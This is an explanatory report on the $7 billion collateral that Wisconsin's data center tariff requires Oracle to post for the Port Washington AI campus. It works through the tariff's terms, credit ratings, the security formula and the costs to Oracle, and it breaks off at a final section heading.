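# Oracle's $7 billion collateral requirement in Wisconsin and its 2026 credit downgrade

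## The Port Washington data center and the $7 billion requirement

Oracle, the American software and cloud computing company, plans to run a data center for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in Port Washington, Wisconsin, a Milwaukee suburb on Lake Michigan. The local electric utility intends to build power plants to supply it. Under a rule that the state's utility regulator adopted in the spring of 2026, a customer of this size must post collateral for the cost of those plants unless its finances are strong enough to qualify for an exemption. Oracle's credit rating was too low to qualify, and the company estimated that it would have to post more than $7 billion.

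The story reached a wide audience in the week of July 20, 2026. On Monday the regulator, the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin, told the *Financial Times* that it had "declined to take action" on a request to reopen the rule. Wallstreetcn's *AI Data Center Costs Face New Uncertainty!* (2026) summarized the newspaper's report the next day and included Oracle's reply that it remained committed to guarantees that would protect Wisconsin's electricity users from risk. *Oracle faces a $7bn bill to power its Wisconsin AI hub* (Stan, 2026) appeared on July 22. A day later, The Jerusalem Post's *AI bet goes awry* linked the $7 billion requirement to Oracle's job cuts and a new credit downgrade, and described the whole project as in jeopardy.

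By then, ten days had passed since the regulator failed to act on the request. The commissioners had until July 10 to take it up but left it off their last agenda before the deadline, according to Wisconsin Watch's *Wisconsin regulators refuse to loosen data center credit rules* (2026). The request came from the utility and two developers, although Stan calls it Oracle's.

The $7 billion is security, meaning cash or a guarantee that the utility can draw on if the customer does not pay. It is neither a fine nor a charge for electricity, as the trade site BTW Media pointed out. Even if Oracle meets its obligations and the utility never draws on the money, Oracle would still have to pay to keep the guarantee in place, which it says would cost more than $100 million a year.

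Both numbers come from Julia Robin, Oracle's vice president of infrastructure capacity and sourcing. She told the commission in a sworn statement in June that Oracle expected to need a letter of credit "in an amount exceeding $7 billion", Wisconsin Public Radio reported. The sum is so large because We Energies, the utility in this case, bases it on the net book value of the power plants and dedicated lines it builds for the customer, as Zenkin (2026) explained in the newsletter of Latitude Media, an energy news company. Net book value is what an asset cost to build, less the depreciation charged so far. Most utilities instead ask a big customer for collateral equal to some months or years of minimum bills.

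### The companies and the regulator

Vantage Data Centers is developing the campus, called Lighthouse, and will operate it. Silver Lake, a technology investment firm, launched Vantage in 2010, and by January 2024 the company had more than 30 data centers running or planned, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Vantage's partner, Cloverleaf Infrastructure, buys land and works with utilities to bring very large amounts of power to a site, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. Cloverleaf does not build data centers.

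Oracle and OpenAI will be the tenants. The campus is part of Stargate, OpenAI's data center building program, and counts toward the 4.5 gigawatts of extra capacity that OpenAI and Oracle had already agreed to develop, according to the joint announcement DigitalBridge (2025) published. Under the arrangement, Oracle has a $300 billion contract to supply OpenAI with computing power.

The Oracle company that sued the commission in June over the security requirement is a subsidiary, Oracle America Cloud Services, Ziehm reported in *Oracle files suit in county over PSC rate decision*. A parent company is not automatically liable for its subsidiary's debts, so a creditor who wants a claim on the parent's money asks for a parent guarantee, which is a promise by the parent to pay those debts. No bank or cash backs this promise, so its value depends on the parent's ability to pay. The utility and the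 developers wanted the commission to accept a parent guarantee from Oracle, but Clean Wisconsin (2026), an environmental group that took part in the case, opposed them.

WEC Energy Group owns Wisconsin Electric Power Company, commonly known as We Energies. We Energies is the largest utility in the state and serves most of southeastern Wisconsin (Duran, 2026, *WEC Energy Group says it’s in talks with more data center developers*). Although We Energies is the creditor in the dispute, it sided with Oracle and asked for looser terms.

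The Public Service Commission has three full-time members and regulates the state's electric, gas and water utilities. It has no power over the permits, construction or operation of data centers, as the commission stressed in *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff* (2026). A utility must serve the customers in its territory, including data centers, and the commission sets the terms of service. It can therefore influence Oracle only through those terms.

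### Cost, schedule and power

On October 22, 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and Vantage announced Lighthouse, a campus of four data centers in Port Washington that would cost more than $15 billion. Vantage owns 1,644 acres there, and Lighthouse would occupy 672 of them, according to the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources page *Port Washington Data Center Proposal*. The partners promised more than 4,000 construction jobs and more than 1,000 long-term jobs.

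The $7 billion is separate from the $15 billion price of the campus. It would be collateral for power plants and lines that the utility owns.

Oracle says it will begin delivery to its customer in the second half of 2027. This is consistent with what WEC's chief executive told investors in May, that the first facility would go online late in 2027. The partners aim to complete the campus in 2028. At the end of July, the utility told investors that the collateral dispute had not changed these dates, as Wisconsin Watch's *We Energies says Oracle dispute won’t derail Port Washington data center* (2026) reported.

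A power line may be the bigger threat to the schedule. *Oracle's Wisconsin Data Center Unmasked* (Raman, 2026) reported that the data firm Aterio had warned in August of years of delay, because American Transmission Company had to restart the approval process for a $1.4 billion high-voltage line. This account is secondhand and comes from a website openly hostile to the project, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from the transmission company would be. Plans for powering the site were also still changing in October, when We Energies proposed letting Oracle draw electricity from the Point Beach nuclear plant, according to *We Energies strikes deal to power Oracle data center with nuclear energy* (Kiefer, 2026).

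Published figures for the campus's power need differ by a factor of four, mostly because they measure different things. The unit is the gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts. By Wisconsin Public Radio's conversion, 350 megawatts is enough for about 280,000 households. The city of Milwaukee has 231,000 households.

The "nearly 1 gigawatt" figure refers to power for the computing equipment alone. Data Center Frontier's *Vantage Data Centers Pours $15B Into Wisconsin AI Campus* puts the planned critical IT load, which is the power that equipment can draw, at about 902 megawatts. A data center needs more than that from the grid because cooling and the rest of the building also use electricity.

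The utility system has to meet a demand of 1.3 gigawatts, the amount the political news service WisPolitics reported the campus would need within the next five years. At the conversion above, that is roughly what a million households use.

WisPolitics also wrote that Port Washington would eventually need up to 3.9 gigawatts, but that figure seems to cover two sites. Duran reported it as the combined growth that WEC expects over five years from Port Washington and the campus Microsoft is building farther south in Mount Pleasant. Clean Wisconsin's *Wisconsin Data Center Power Needs Analysis and Comparison* (2025) gives the same total for the two places but splits it differently, between the first phase of Microsoft's project and the full development of Vantage's. Vantage has more land beyond the Lighthouse campus, so demand at Port Washington could well exceed 1.3 gigawatts someday.

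Port Washington is not Oracle's biggest project by power, though some accounts call it the biggest. According to Earthjustice's *Advocates Disappointed by Michigan PSC Decision to Fast-Track Opaque DTE Deal*, Oracle and OpenAI have proposed a 1.4-gigawatt data center in Michigan, which is larger than the Wisconsin site by either measure of that site's power. The Jerusalem Post's wording, "one of its flagship projects", is safer.

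Zenkin instead claims that the campus will be the largest data center project in Wisconsin's history. That is also doubtful if size is measured by electricity. WEC's figure for both projects is 3.9 gigawatts, of which 1.3 are for Port Washington. That leaves 2.6 for Microsoft, twice as much. Oracle's lawsuit only called the campus "one of the largest private investments in Wisconsin history".

### Tariffs, stranded costs and credit ratings

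A tariff is the set of regulator-approved rates and conditions under which a utility serves a class of customers. A household's tariff might consist of a fixed monthly charge and a price per kilowatt-hour. We Energies' Very Large Customer tariff covers customers that need at least 100 megawatts and includes conditions that households don't face, such as a minimum term of 15 years and the requirement to post collateral.

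That demand is meant to protect against stranded costs, the unrecovered costs of equipment whose intended customer has left or failed. Suppose the utility spends $1 billion on a power plant for one data center. (The Red Oak Ridge plant, which We Energies has proposed for the town of Paris, would cost more than that.) If the data center's operator goes bankrupt after its payments have covered $200 million of the cost, the remaining $800 million is stranded. The utility may reduce the loss by finding another use for the plant, but other customers could have to cover the rest through their rates.

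Security changes who bears that loss. If the operator had deposited $800 million in cash, the utility would keep what it was owed. A letter of credit gives the utility the same protection, but with a bank's money. The bank pays when the utility presents its demand, then must try to recover the sum from the bankrupt operator. The operator pays the bank a yearly fee for taking on this risk. At 1 percent, for example, an $800 million letter would cost $8 million a year. Oracle would almost certainly choose a letter of credit over a deposit to avoid tying up its cash, but Robin doubted that any single bank would write one for the full amount, as Global Trade Review's *Oracle battles US state authorities over data centre LC rules* reported.

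Whether a company has to post security depends first on its credit rating. A rating is an agency's grade of how likely a borrower is to repay, and each step on the scale is called a notch. Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Moody's, two of the main agencies, use different labels for the same steps. On the S&P scale, ratings of BBB- and above are investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or junk. A company downgraded from BBB- to BB+ falls only one notch, but it drops below investment grade, which is the threshold many lenders care about most.

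| S&P | Moody's | Where it matters here |
|---|---|---|
| A- | A3 | Lowest rating that meets the tariff's requirement |
| BBB+ | Baa1 | |
| BBB | Baa2 | Oracle's S&P rating until July 9, 2026 |
| BBB- | Baa3 | Oracle's S&P rating after the cut; lowest investment grade |
| BB+ | Ba1 | Highest junk rating |

### The rule came before the downgrade

The dates show that the downgrade could not have caused the $7 billion collateral requirement, though several July reports discussed the two together in a way that could give that impression. The Jerusalem Post came close to saying so when it described the cut from BBB to BBB- and then introduced the collateral with "As a result".

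In July 2025, S&P kept Oracle's rating at BBB but changed its outlook to negative, a warning that a cut might follow, according to *Oracle faces negative outlook at S&P as cloud growth strains cash flow*. The Wisconsin commission voted on the tariff on April 24, 2026, and issued its final decision on May 21, with a minimum credit rating of A-. Oracle was then two notches below that minimum. In a sworn statement in June, the company gave its ratings as BBB and Baa2, a passage that Clean Wisconsin later quoted against it. The estimate of more than $7 billion in collateral comes from the same statement. S&P cut Oracle's rating to BBB- on July 9, a month after the statement, according to PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit*.

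Press accounts have also misstated the distance. Zenkin put BBB one notch below A-, but it is two notches below, with BBB+ in between. Milwaukee NNS, a local news service, gave the threshold as "AAA-". S&P has no such grade, and a threshold near AAA would be far stricter than the actual one.

The downgrade also did not increase the collateral requirement. The amount depends on the value of the plants and lines, so a customer rated BBB- owes the same as one rated BBB. A better rating alone would not have exempted Oracle, because the tariff also sets requirements for tangible assets and liquidity, which Oracle said it could not meet.

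The July 9 downgrade from BBB did leave Oracle three notches below the exemption instead of two, and one notch above junk instead of two. The timing was convenient for the commission, which had already set its rating threshold, because We Energies had defended Oracle as financially sound in June.

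## How Wisconsin's data center tariff assigns the cost of new power plants

The collateral rule is part of a pair of tariffs that We Energies asked the commission to approve in March 2025. The utility had started work on them when Microsoft announced its plans for southeastern Wisconsin. Kate Phillips, a lawyer for the utility's parent company, said the tariffs were meant to keep other customers from paying the costs of serving data centers, according to WisBusiness' *Customer advocates seeking changes to We Energies' data center rate proposal*.

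A utility normally adds a new power plant to its rate base, the pool of investments that its customers pay for together through their rates. We Energies keeps a plant built for a data center out of this pool, and the data center pays for it under a separate contract. This protects other customers from the plant's cost as long as the data center keeps paying.

The Public Service Commission of Wisconsin reviewed the utility's plan for a year in docket 6630-TE-113, then voted in April to approve the tariffs with stricter terms. It issued its written final decision in May. On the day of the vote, the commission noted that rejecting the plan outright would have let large data centers receive electricity without any conditions designed to protect other customers.

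### Signing on and paying for a plant

Any We Energies customer that reaches the 100-megawatt threshold must take service on these terms. All the residents of Ozaukee County, which includes Port Washington, together use about 100 megawatts, according to a commission court filing described in Halbig Ziehm's *PSC fires back in rate rule fight with Oracle*.

The Very Large Customer tariff charges the customer for energy purchases, substations, local lines, transmission and administration, as the law firm Fredrikson (2026) explained shortly before the vote. Its companion, the Bespoke Resources tariff, charges for power plants. Wisconsin Electric's *Application Foundry Ridge Energy Center* (2025), a request to build a gas plant, defines a Bespoke Resource as a generating or storage resource, or a portion of one, that the utility owns and operates and dedicates to a participating customer. A data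 center can therefore subscribe to a whole plant or to parts of several.

For each plant, the utility and the customer negotiate a Resource Agreement and submit it to the commission for approval. The customer then pays the full cost of its share. In return, it receives whatever the plant earns from selling excess power, along with any renewable energy credits.

The cost includes a profit for the utility. According to WEC Energy Group's *WEC Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the commission approved a return on equity of 10.48 to 10.98 percent and an equity ratio, the share of capital that shareholders supply, of 57 percent. On a $1 billion plant, the return would be about $60 million a year at first and shrink as the plant depreciates. We Energies gains from building plants for data centers, which may be one reason it took Oracle's side.

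A customer must take service for at least 15 years, but its obligation to pay for a particular plant can last longer. Fredrikson explained that the proposal required the customer to pay for a Bespoke Resource over the resource's whole life, or for 20 years if it was a wind or solar project.

The promise that data centers will pay their full costs is weaker for long-distance transmission lines than for power plants. Federal law prevents a utility from billing a data center for transmission until the site starts drawing power, so other customers may have to cover some costs in the meantime, WisPolitics reported. The commission responded by requiring data centers to pay transmission fees on their projected or actual use, whichever is higher, once service begins. Commissioner Marcus Hawkins called this a "very minimal step in the right direction" because it does nothing for the customers of other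 utilities who share the cost of the same lines.

### What a customer owes if it leaves

Under We Energies' proposal, a customer that ends its agreement after a plant has started running is liable for its share of the plant's remaining net book value. *Direct Testimony of Steven Kihm on Behalf of Citizens Utility Board*, submitted in January 2026, quotes the clause. Kihm is the chief economist of the board, a consumer group that represents the utility's customers.

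Under that clause, We Energies first considers whether anyone else needs the plant. If so, it asks the commission to let it assign the departing customer's share to another customer or move it into the rate base. If the commission agrees, the departing customer owes nothing more for the plant. If the commission refuses, the customer must reimburse the utility for the book value, including financing costs from the construction period, less whatever the utility recovers elsewhere.

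A customer that leaves after a full 15-year term could still owe a large amount. If a gas plant cost $1.2 billion and depreciated evenly over 30 years, for example, the customer could owe $600 million.

The security exists in case a customer goes bankrupt and cannot pay. The commission's staff asked We Energies who would cover the costs if the security also ran out. The utility replied that it did not believe this would happen, because the security would always match the most the customer could owe.

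Kihm was not satisfied with that answer and pointed out that the termination clause never mentioned shareholders. Kihm wanted shareholders to absorb any unrecovered cost by default, with ordinary customers taking over a plant only if they needed the capacity and no cheaper source was available. The commission did decide that if ordinary customers take over a plant that stops serving data centers, they will pay the utility a lower return on equity for it, according to WisPolitics.

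### How much security, and when

The security equals the total net book value of all the Bespoke Resources to which the customer subscribes. As a formula:

Security = the sum, over all subscribed resources, of share × (cost − depreciation to date)

The formula includes the customer's share because a portion of a plant counts as a Bespoke Resource. Suppose a data center takes all of the $1.2 billion gas plant above and half of an $800 million wind farm that depreciates over 20 years. When both are new, the customer must post $1.2 billion plus $400 million, or $1.6 billion. Ten years later, the gas plant's book value is $800 million and the customer's half of the wind farm is worth $200 million on the books, so the requirement falls to $1 billion. If the customer then subscribes to all of a new $500 million plant, the requirement rises to $1.5 billion.

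The customer must first post security by the date the commission approves the Resource Agreement for a plant, which can be well before the plant is finished, when its book value is still small. We Energies would recalculate the amount by October 15 each year, and the customer would have to bring its security up to the new level by January 1. The amount probably grows during construction, since the utility told the commission's staff that it would set the security at the forecast maximum the customer could owe "at that point in time".

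These details come from the proposed wording that Kihm quoted. The final decision kept net book value as the basis. In June, after the decision, Oracle's Julia Robin objected to posting cash or letters of credit "equivalent to the net book value of generation assets" (Wisconsin Public Radio, *Oracle Sues Wisconsin Regulators Over Data Center Financing Rules*, 2026). Neither the commission's summary of its changes nor Clean Wisconsin's account of the final decision mentions a new schedule, so the proposed dates probably still apply.

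The security depends on what the utility has built for the customer. Another utility, Alliant, serves Meta's 220-megawatt data center in Beaver Dam and does not expect to build new generation for it, WisPolitics reported. Meta could therefore avoid posting any security for the site, a possibility Robin complained about.

### What the commission changed

| Term | We Energies' proposal | Approved tariff |
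|---|---|---|
| Demand at which the tariff applies | 500 megawatts | 100 megawatts |
| Minimum term | 10 years | 15 years |
| Customer's share of plant costs | 100 percent, or 75 percent under a "capacity-only" option | 100 percent |
| Ratings needed for exemption from security | BBB and Baa2 | A- and A3 |
| Further test for exemption | Tangible net worth of 2 times the security, or liquidity above 10 times | The same |
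| Utility's power to waive the exemption requirements | At its sole discretion | None |

A 500-megawatt threshold would have excluded a data center the size of Meta's from the tariff. The commission set the threshold at 100 megawatts because new generation projects of that size or larger typically need its approval, according to Wisconsin Public Radio.

The commission removed the capacity-only option, which would have left other customers with 25 percent of a plant's construction costs ($250 million for a $1 billion plant) and all of its fuel costs. Phillips had defended the split by citing a "safety valve" under which the utility would adjust the percentages if costs exceeded projections, so that other customers did not pay more than their fair share. Hawkins had objected that these customers could pay a quarter of the cost of something they might not need.

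We Energies and Microsoft both praised the April ruling. Within seven weeks, the utility was asking the commission to reopen the part about security.

A customer can avoid posting security if its finances are strong enough. The proposal required credit ratings of at least BBB from S&P and Baa2 from Moody's, and the customer also had to pass one of two tests. Either its tangible net worth, after subtracting commitments and contingent liabilities, had to be twice the required security, or its liquidity had to be more than ten times the security. Tangible net worth is what a company owns minus what it owes, leaving out assets such as patents and goodwill. Liquidity is the money it can get quickly.

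The final decision raised the required ratings to A- and A3 but kept the financial tests. Zenkin said the tests still applied at the same multiples, and that other utilities with an A- requirement look only at the rating. WisPolitics likewise reported in June that customers had to meet liquidity and tangible asset benchmarks in addition to the rating. Some news stories mention only the rating, which makes the exemption sound easier to get than it is.

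The tests are demanding for Oracle. To be exempt from posting $7 billion of security, a customer would need $14 billion of tangible net worth or more than $70 billion of liquidity. Oracle had about $40 billion in cash in June. Its stock market value of almost $600 billion does not count toward either test because it reflects what investors expect the company to earn. Microsoft and Vantage both qualify, according to WisPolitics. Vantage's exemption does not help Oracle, which wants to be a separate customer at the campus.

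### The case for making every customer post security

Kihm opposed any exemption, arguing in testimony that a credit rating gives too little warning. The main example was Enron, an energy trading company that was the seventh-largest company in the United States by market value in August 2000. By Kihm's account, Moody's affirmed Enron's Baa1 rating on October 29, 2001, and Enron filed for bankruptcy 34 days later.

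Under the proposal, an exempt customer that no longer met the requirements might have to provide a letter of credit. Kihm also objected that a company in acute distress would find it difficult, if not impossible, to obtain one for billions of dollars.

Kihm was skeptical of the net worth and liquidity tests because a failing company can lose both faster than the utility can respond. Kihm also complained that We Energies would rely on customers' own statements about their finances, "with no monitoring or reporting requirements". That overstates the problem, since the clause Kihm quoted does require quarterly financial statements to prove liquidity. It is less clear how the utility would check a customer's net worth.

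Security that a customer had already posted could also lapse, because a letter of credit expires unless the customer renews it. If the customer failed to renew, the proposed tariff allowed We Energies to draw on the letter immediately but did not require it to. Kihm feared that the utility might wait, hoping a struggling customer would recover, until the letter expired.

The example was BlackBerry, a phone maker whose market value peaked above $80 billion in 2008. In 2010 it seemed to be making a comeback against the iPhone, but by 2012 it had lost 95 percent of its peak value. A creditor who had given BlackBerry more time in 2010 would have regretted it.

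The testimony therefore recommended deleting the exemption, so that every very large customer would have to post security from the start. Kihm also criticized the clause that let We Energies waive the exemption requirements at its "sole discretion", which could have defeated their purpose.

### Why the commission kept an exemption

In its final decision, the commission wrote that it shared the Citizens Utility Board's concerns but was "not convinced that it is necessary" to require security in all cases, according to Clean Wisconsin. To address those concerns, it removed We Energies' power to waive the requirements. It also raised the minimum rating, citing the danger that the utility would make agreements with "potentially risky" customers.

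Indiana and Ohio already used the new threshold of A- and A3, and both Microsoft and the Citizens Utility Board had recommended following those states, Zenkin reported. Microsoft had little to lose by supporting a stricter threshold, since it qualified anyway. The utility board had wanted no exemption, but later called the commission's choice a "reasonable approach".

Tom Content, executive director of the Citizens Utility Board of Wisconsin, explained the collateral rule in Wisconsin Public Radio's *We Energies, Oracle Want Looser Financial Protections for Data Centers* (2026). A company must either put up the money or have a credit rating strong enough to suggest that it could find the money if things went wrong. If a company that safe had to provide a letter of credit, it would pay a bank every year for protection that other customers would be unlikely to need.

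The higher minimum rating addresses part of Kihm's argument. Enron's Baa1 rating was one notch above the Baa2 minimum that We Energies proposed and one notch below the A3 minimum that the commission adopted. A month before its collapse, Enron could have passed the proposed rating test but would have failed the approved one, even if its rating had already slipped to Baa2. The higher minimum also requires a declining company to post security earlier, while it still has a reasonable chance of getting a letter of credit.

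The tariff still leaves some risk because a company with an A- rating posts no collateral. If its business collapsed quickly, We Energies would have to demand billions from it in the middle of a crisis. Only collateral posted in advance would prevent that. The commission accepted this risk only for the strongest companies.

We Energies' lawyers told the commission that Intel, Tesla and Micron also have BBB ratings, according to Wisconsin Watch (2026). Robin claimed that only a handful of companies in the world could meet the requirements.

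The lawyers also argued that the full book value overstates what other customers could lose. If Oracle went bankrupt, the power plants built to serve it would still exist and could supply electricity to someone else. This is true, and the termination clause allows for it. But a slump in AI that ruined Oracle would probably hurt other data center operators too, and they are the most obvious buyers for that much power. We Energies expects data center customers to increase the size of its system by half or more within five years, so a slump might leave far more spare capacity than households and ordinary businesses could use.

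### Would Oracle have qualified under the original proposal?

Oracle blames the commission's changes for these costs. In the lawsuit it filed in June, the company said it relied on We Energies' original plan when it decided to invest in Port Washington and would not have faced the costs under that plan, Ziehm reported. The original terms do not fully support this claim.

Oracle's credit ratings in June 2026, BBB and Baa2, were exactly the minimum We Energies had proposed for the exemption, so Oracle would have met the rating requirement. But the proposal already included a net worth or liquidity test as well, which Oracle said it could not meet. Even if Oracle had met both requirements, it would have needed a waiver from the utility.

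After the July downgrade to BBB-, Oracle would also have failed the proposed rating requirement. Kihm's testimony described BBB and Baa2 as the bottom of investment grade, which blurred the difference between BBB and BBB-. The proposal required a customer to maintain both ratings, so a Baa2 from Moody's could not have made up for a BBB- from S&P, and if Oracle had been granted an exemption in June, it would no longer have qualified in July.

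| | Proposed tariff | Approved tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle at BBB (June 2026) | Meets the rating, fails the financial tests; exempt only with a waiver | Fails the rating and the financial tests; no waiver available |
| Oracle at BBB- (after July 9) | Fails the rating and the financial tests; exempt only with a waiver | Fails the rating and the financial tests; no waiver available |

The commission therefore affected Oracle's eligibility by removing the waiver, not by raising the minimum rating. We Energies could have used the waiver to excuse Oracle from the rating requirement, the financial tests or both without anyone's approval. It probably would have, since it later argued that some "highly creditworthy companies" fail the tests while presenting little risk of default. The commission described the dispute similarly in its July court filing, where it accused Oracle of wanting to keep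 its dealings with the utility free of commission scrutiny.

Oracle might also have had a cheaper way to comply without an exemption. According to Kihm, We Energies had proposed to accept guarantees from a customer's affiliates as security, as well as cash and letters of credit. If a guarantee from Oracle Corporation had been enough, its subsidiary could have covered the full $7 billion without paying a bank. Zenkin also lists guarantees as an accepted form of security under the approved tariff, but the utility and the developers had to ask for special permission for Oracle to use one. Perhaps the guarantor has to meet the same financial requirements as an exempt customer, in which case Oracle Corporation's guarantee would not qualify.

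## What posting $7 billion of security would cost Oracle

The $7 billion estimate comes from one document, Julia Robin's June affidavit. In the passage that Wisconsin Public Radio quoted, Robin wrote that Oracle would "ultimately" have to post that much, a word many later reports left out. Oracle would not need the full $7 billion when it signs up, because the plants' book value is small when construction begins.

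### What the estimate assumes

The $7 billion estimate is a forecast of what We Energies will spend. Robin put 10 percent of the requirement at about $700 million, which WisPolitics described as 10 percent of the value of the plants built for the campus. Oracle therefore seems to assume that the utility will build about $7 billion of plants and dedicated lines for it. That is about $5.4 billion for each of the 1.3 gigawatts the campus is expected to need. The utility would need more than 1.3 gigawatts of plants to meet that demand reliably, because equipment breaks down and wind and solar farms produce power only part of the time.

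The security should shrink if the October proposal to supply Oracle from the Point Beach nuclear plant reduces the need for new plants, but it could exceed Robin's estimate if the campus expands.

Nobody outside Oracle appears to have confirmed the number. At the end of July, WisBusiness' *WEC Energy Group CEO confident Oracle will meet collateral requirements* (2026) still attributed it to Oracle, and BTW Media noted that it was not final. In its response to Oracle's lawsuit, Clean Wisconsin (2026) said it lacked the information to judge several of the company's claims. It also reserved the right to ask the judge to strike facts outside the commission's record. These would probably include the affidavit, because Oracle submitted it after the final decision. Lawyers often include such statements in their responses as a precaution, so they are not evidence that the estimate is wrong.

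The best support for the estimate is indirect. We Energies, which knows what it plans to build, relied on the affidavit in its own request to the commission. But the utility and Oracle were both trying to show that the rule was too expensive, so neither had a reason to prefer a low number.

### Numbers that news reports confuse

Banks would charge $100 million each year to guarantee the $7 billion of security. News reports often confuse the two amounts, but *Tech heavyweight Oracle challenges Wisconsin data center rules* (Tomich, 2026) correctly describes the $100 million as fees.

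Other reports confused the fee with the security. In June, Wisconsin Watch wrote that Oracle would have to provide deposits or letters of credit "exceeding $100 million per year". Latitude Media's *Does Oracle actually have a case against Wisconsin's data center rule* also mentioned posting security of more than $100 million a year, although it gave the $7 billion figure in the same sentence. If Oracle posted only $100 million a year, We Energies would hold $1.5 billion after 15 years. Plants that cost $7 billion and depreciated over 30 years would still have a book value of $3.5 billion by then.

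The only collateral in the hundreds of millions of dollars was the $700 million letter of credit that Oracle offered as a compromise. A reader of Wisconsin Watch (2026) could easily conclude that Oracle had to post hundreds of millions, because in July it used "hundreds of millions" for the cost of building a power plant, shortly before describing Oracle's $100 million a year as "financial security payments".

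### Cash, a letter of credit or a parent guarantee

The cost depends on the form of the security. The table compares the options for a $7 billion requirement. The cost of posting cash is calculated assuming that Oracle borrows at 6 percent and earns 4 percent on its deposit.

| Form of security | Yearly cost to Oracle | What We Energies could collect if Oracle Corporation went bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
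| Letter of credit | About $100 million | $7 billion from the banks |
| Cash deposit | About $140 million | $7 billion from the deposit |
| Parent guarantee | Almost nothing | Whatever the bankruptcy pays |
| Letter of credit for 10 percent, parent guarantee for the rest | About $10 million | $700 million from the banks, plus whatever the bankruptcy pays |

Robin's estimates of $100 million in annual fees and $7 billion in security imply that a letter of credit would cost about 1.4 percent a year. Both numbers are minimums, so the actual rate could differ. Robin wrote that the fees "could easily exceed" $100 million, according to Global Trade Review, so Oracle may have expected to pay more.

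A bank treats a letter of credit it issues much like a loan, because it might have to pay the full amount and then collect from Oracle. It holds capital against possible losses and counts the letter toward its limit on how much it will risk on one company. If a bank will risk up to $1 billion on Oracle and issues a $400 million letter, it can lend Oracle only $600 million more.

This is why Robin expected to need a consortium. If 20 banks shared the letter equally, each would take on $350 million of risk. Oracle probably needs some of the same banks for its other borrowing, so losing room to borrow could hurt it more than the fee. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that Oracle planned to raise another $40 billion through debt and equity in its 2027 fiscal year.

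With a cash deposit, Oracle would avoid the bank fee but have $7 billion less to spend on data centers. It would probably borrow more to make up the difference, so the cost of the deposit is the interest on that borrowing minus any interest the deposit earns. At the assumed borrowing rate of 6 percent, Oracle would pay $420 million a year in interest. If the deposit earned 4 percent, or $280 million a year, the net cost would be $140 million, compared with the full $420 million if it earned nothing.

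A cash deposit would be cheaper than the letter of credit only if it earned within 1.4 percentage points of Oracle's borrowing rate. If Oracle borrowed at 6 percent, for example, the deposit would have to earn more than 4.6 percent. The deposit would also use more than a sixth of the roughly $40 billion in cash that Oracle held in June, when the company was spending far more than it earned.

A parent guarantee would cost Oracle little more than legal fees, because no outside party would charge it for taking on the risk.

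The guarantee would still have some value. If OpenAI stopped renting the campus and Oracle's subsidiary quit paying for the plants, We Energies could collect from the parent, Oracle Corporation, as long as it stayed solvent. If the parent went bankrupt, the utility would be one of its unsecured creditors. If those creditors recovered, for example, 40 cents on the dollar, We Energies would get $2.8 billion of a $7 billion claim and lose the other $4.2 billion.

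The utility's lawyers considered that outcome remote. According to Wisconsin Watch, they argued that Oracle would have to lose tens of billions of dollars in value before its creditors lost anything. Clean Wisconsin responded that Oracle's stock had lost as much as $72 billion in value the day after the companies made their request. The stock market still valued Oracle at more than $500 billion, so the drop does not refute the lawyers' argument, but it shows how fast the value protecting creditors can shrink. A company near bankruptcy would have little of that value left.

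Oracle's compromise would have saved it most of what a parent guarantee would have. At the same 1.4 percent rate, a $700 million letter of credit would have cost about $10 million a year instead of $100 million. But the banks would have guaranteed only a tenth of the plants' value.

### Is the fee out of proportion to the risk?

Robin claimed in Oracle's affidavit that companies rated BBB meet their obligations 99.87 percent of the time, according to The Next Web's *Oracle says one AI data centre could cost it a $7bn power*. If that is a yearly rate, as seems likely, the chance of default in any year is 0.13 percent. Even if a default cost We Energies the full $7 billion, the expected loss would be 0.0013 × $7 billion, or about $9 million a year. The letter of credit would cost Oracle eleven times that each year.

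The calculation understates the risk. A yearly default rate of 0.13 percent adds up to about 1.9 percent over a 15-year term, assuming the company stays at BBB. Oracle lost that rating a month after the affidavit. Oracle has also bet heavily on one industry, while the 0.13 percent rate is an average across companies in many.

Oracle's own estimate of the fee, 1.4 percent, also weakens its argument. If banks were sure that Oracle was as safe as Robin claimed, they would probably compete to guarantee its debts for less. The fee also covers the banks' capital and profit, so it does not mean that they expect 1.4 percent of such companies to default each year.

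### How the cost would fall over time

Suppose We Energies completes $7 billion of plants for Oracle on a single day, depreciates them evenly over 30 years and builds nothing more. The plants' book value then falls by $233 million a year, and the fee falls with it if the banks keep charging the same rate.

| Year of operation | Security at the start of the year | Fee for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7.0 billion | $100 million |
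| 5 | $6.1 billion | $87 million |
| 10 | $4.9 billion | $70 million |
| 15 | $3.7 billion | $53 million |

Oracle would pay the banks about $1.15 billion over the 15 years. The plants would still have a book value of $3.5 billion at the end, so Oracle would have to keep posting security for as long as it subscribed to them.

In practice, We Energies will probably finish the plants at different times. The security would then rise for some years before falling, and its peak could be lower than the plants' total cost because the oldest ones would have partly depreciated by then. If the utility wrote off any wind and solar farms over 20 years, they would also depreciate faster than the example assumes.

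### How large an obstacle is it?

For Oracle, $100 million a year is a small expense. It equals 0.7 percent of the campus's $15 billion price and about ten hours of the company's planned capital spending, which The Next Web reported as $90 billion to $95 billion this fiscal year.

The fee looks larger next to Oracle's other payments for the plants. In the first year of the example above, Oracle would pay $233 million for depreciation and about $420 million for the utility's profit, at the return the commission approved. Those payments total about $650 million, before fuel, staff and the interest on the utility's debt. The bank fee would add less than a sixth to what Oracle pays for the plants. That extra expense might matter to a company choosing between two states, but it is unlikely to stop a campus already under construction.

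Robin warned that the cost of the collateral would be "a deterrent at best or prohibitive at worst for many firms". This could well be true of smaller companies, which might not find banks willing to guarantee billions of dollars at any price. The warning is less convincing for Oracle, which told the court that it had already invested billions in the project. Robin also pointed out that Oracle had raised $30 billion in a single day this year. That money may not have come from banks that would issue the letter, but a company that can raise so much so quickly can probably arrange $7 billion of guarantees.

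The utility's parent company, WEC Energy Group, seems to agree. Its chief executive, Scott Lauber, told analysts in late July that he was confident Oracle would meet the requirements (Kaeding, 2026, *WEC CEO Says Oracle Will Meet Tough Data Center Finance Rules*). Lauber had an obvious interest in reassuring investors about such a large customer. Still, his message was very different from the June request, in which the utility's lawyers warned that the rule would limit billions of dollars of investment in Wisconsin.

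### What the downgrade changes

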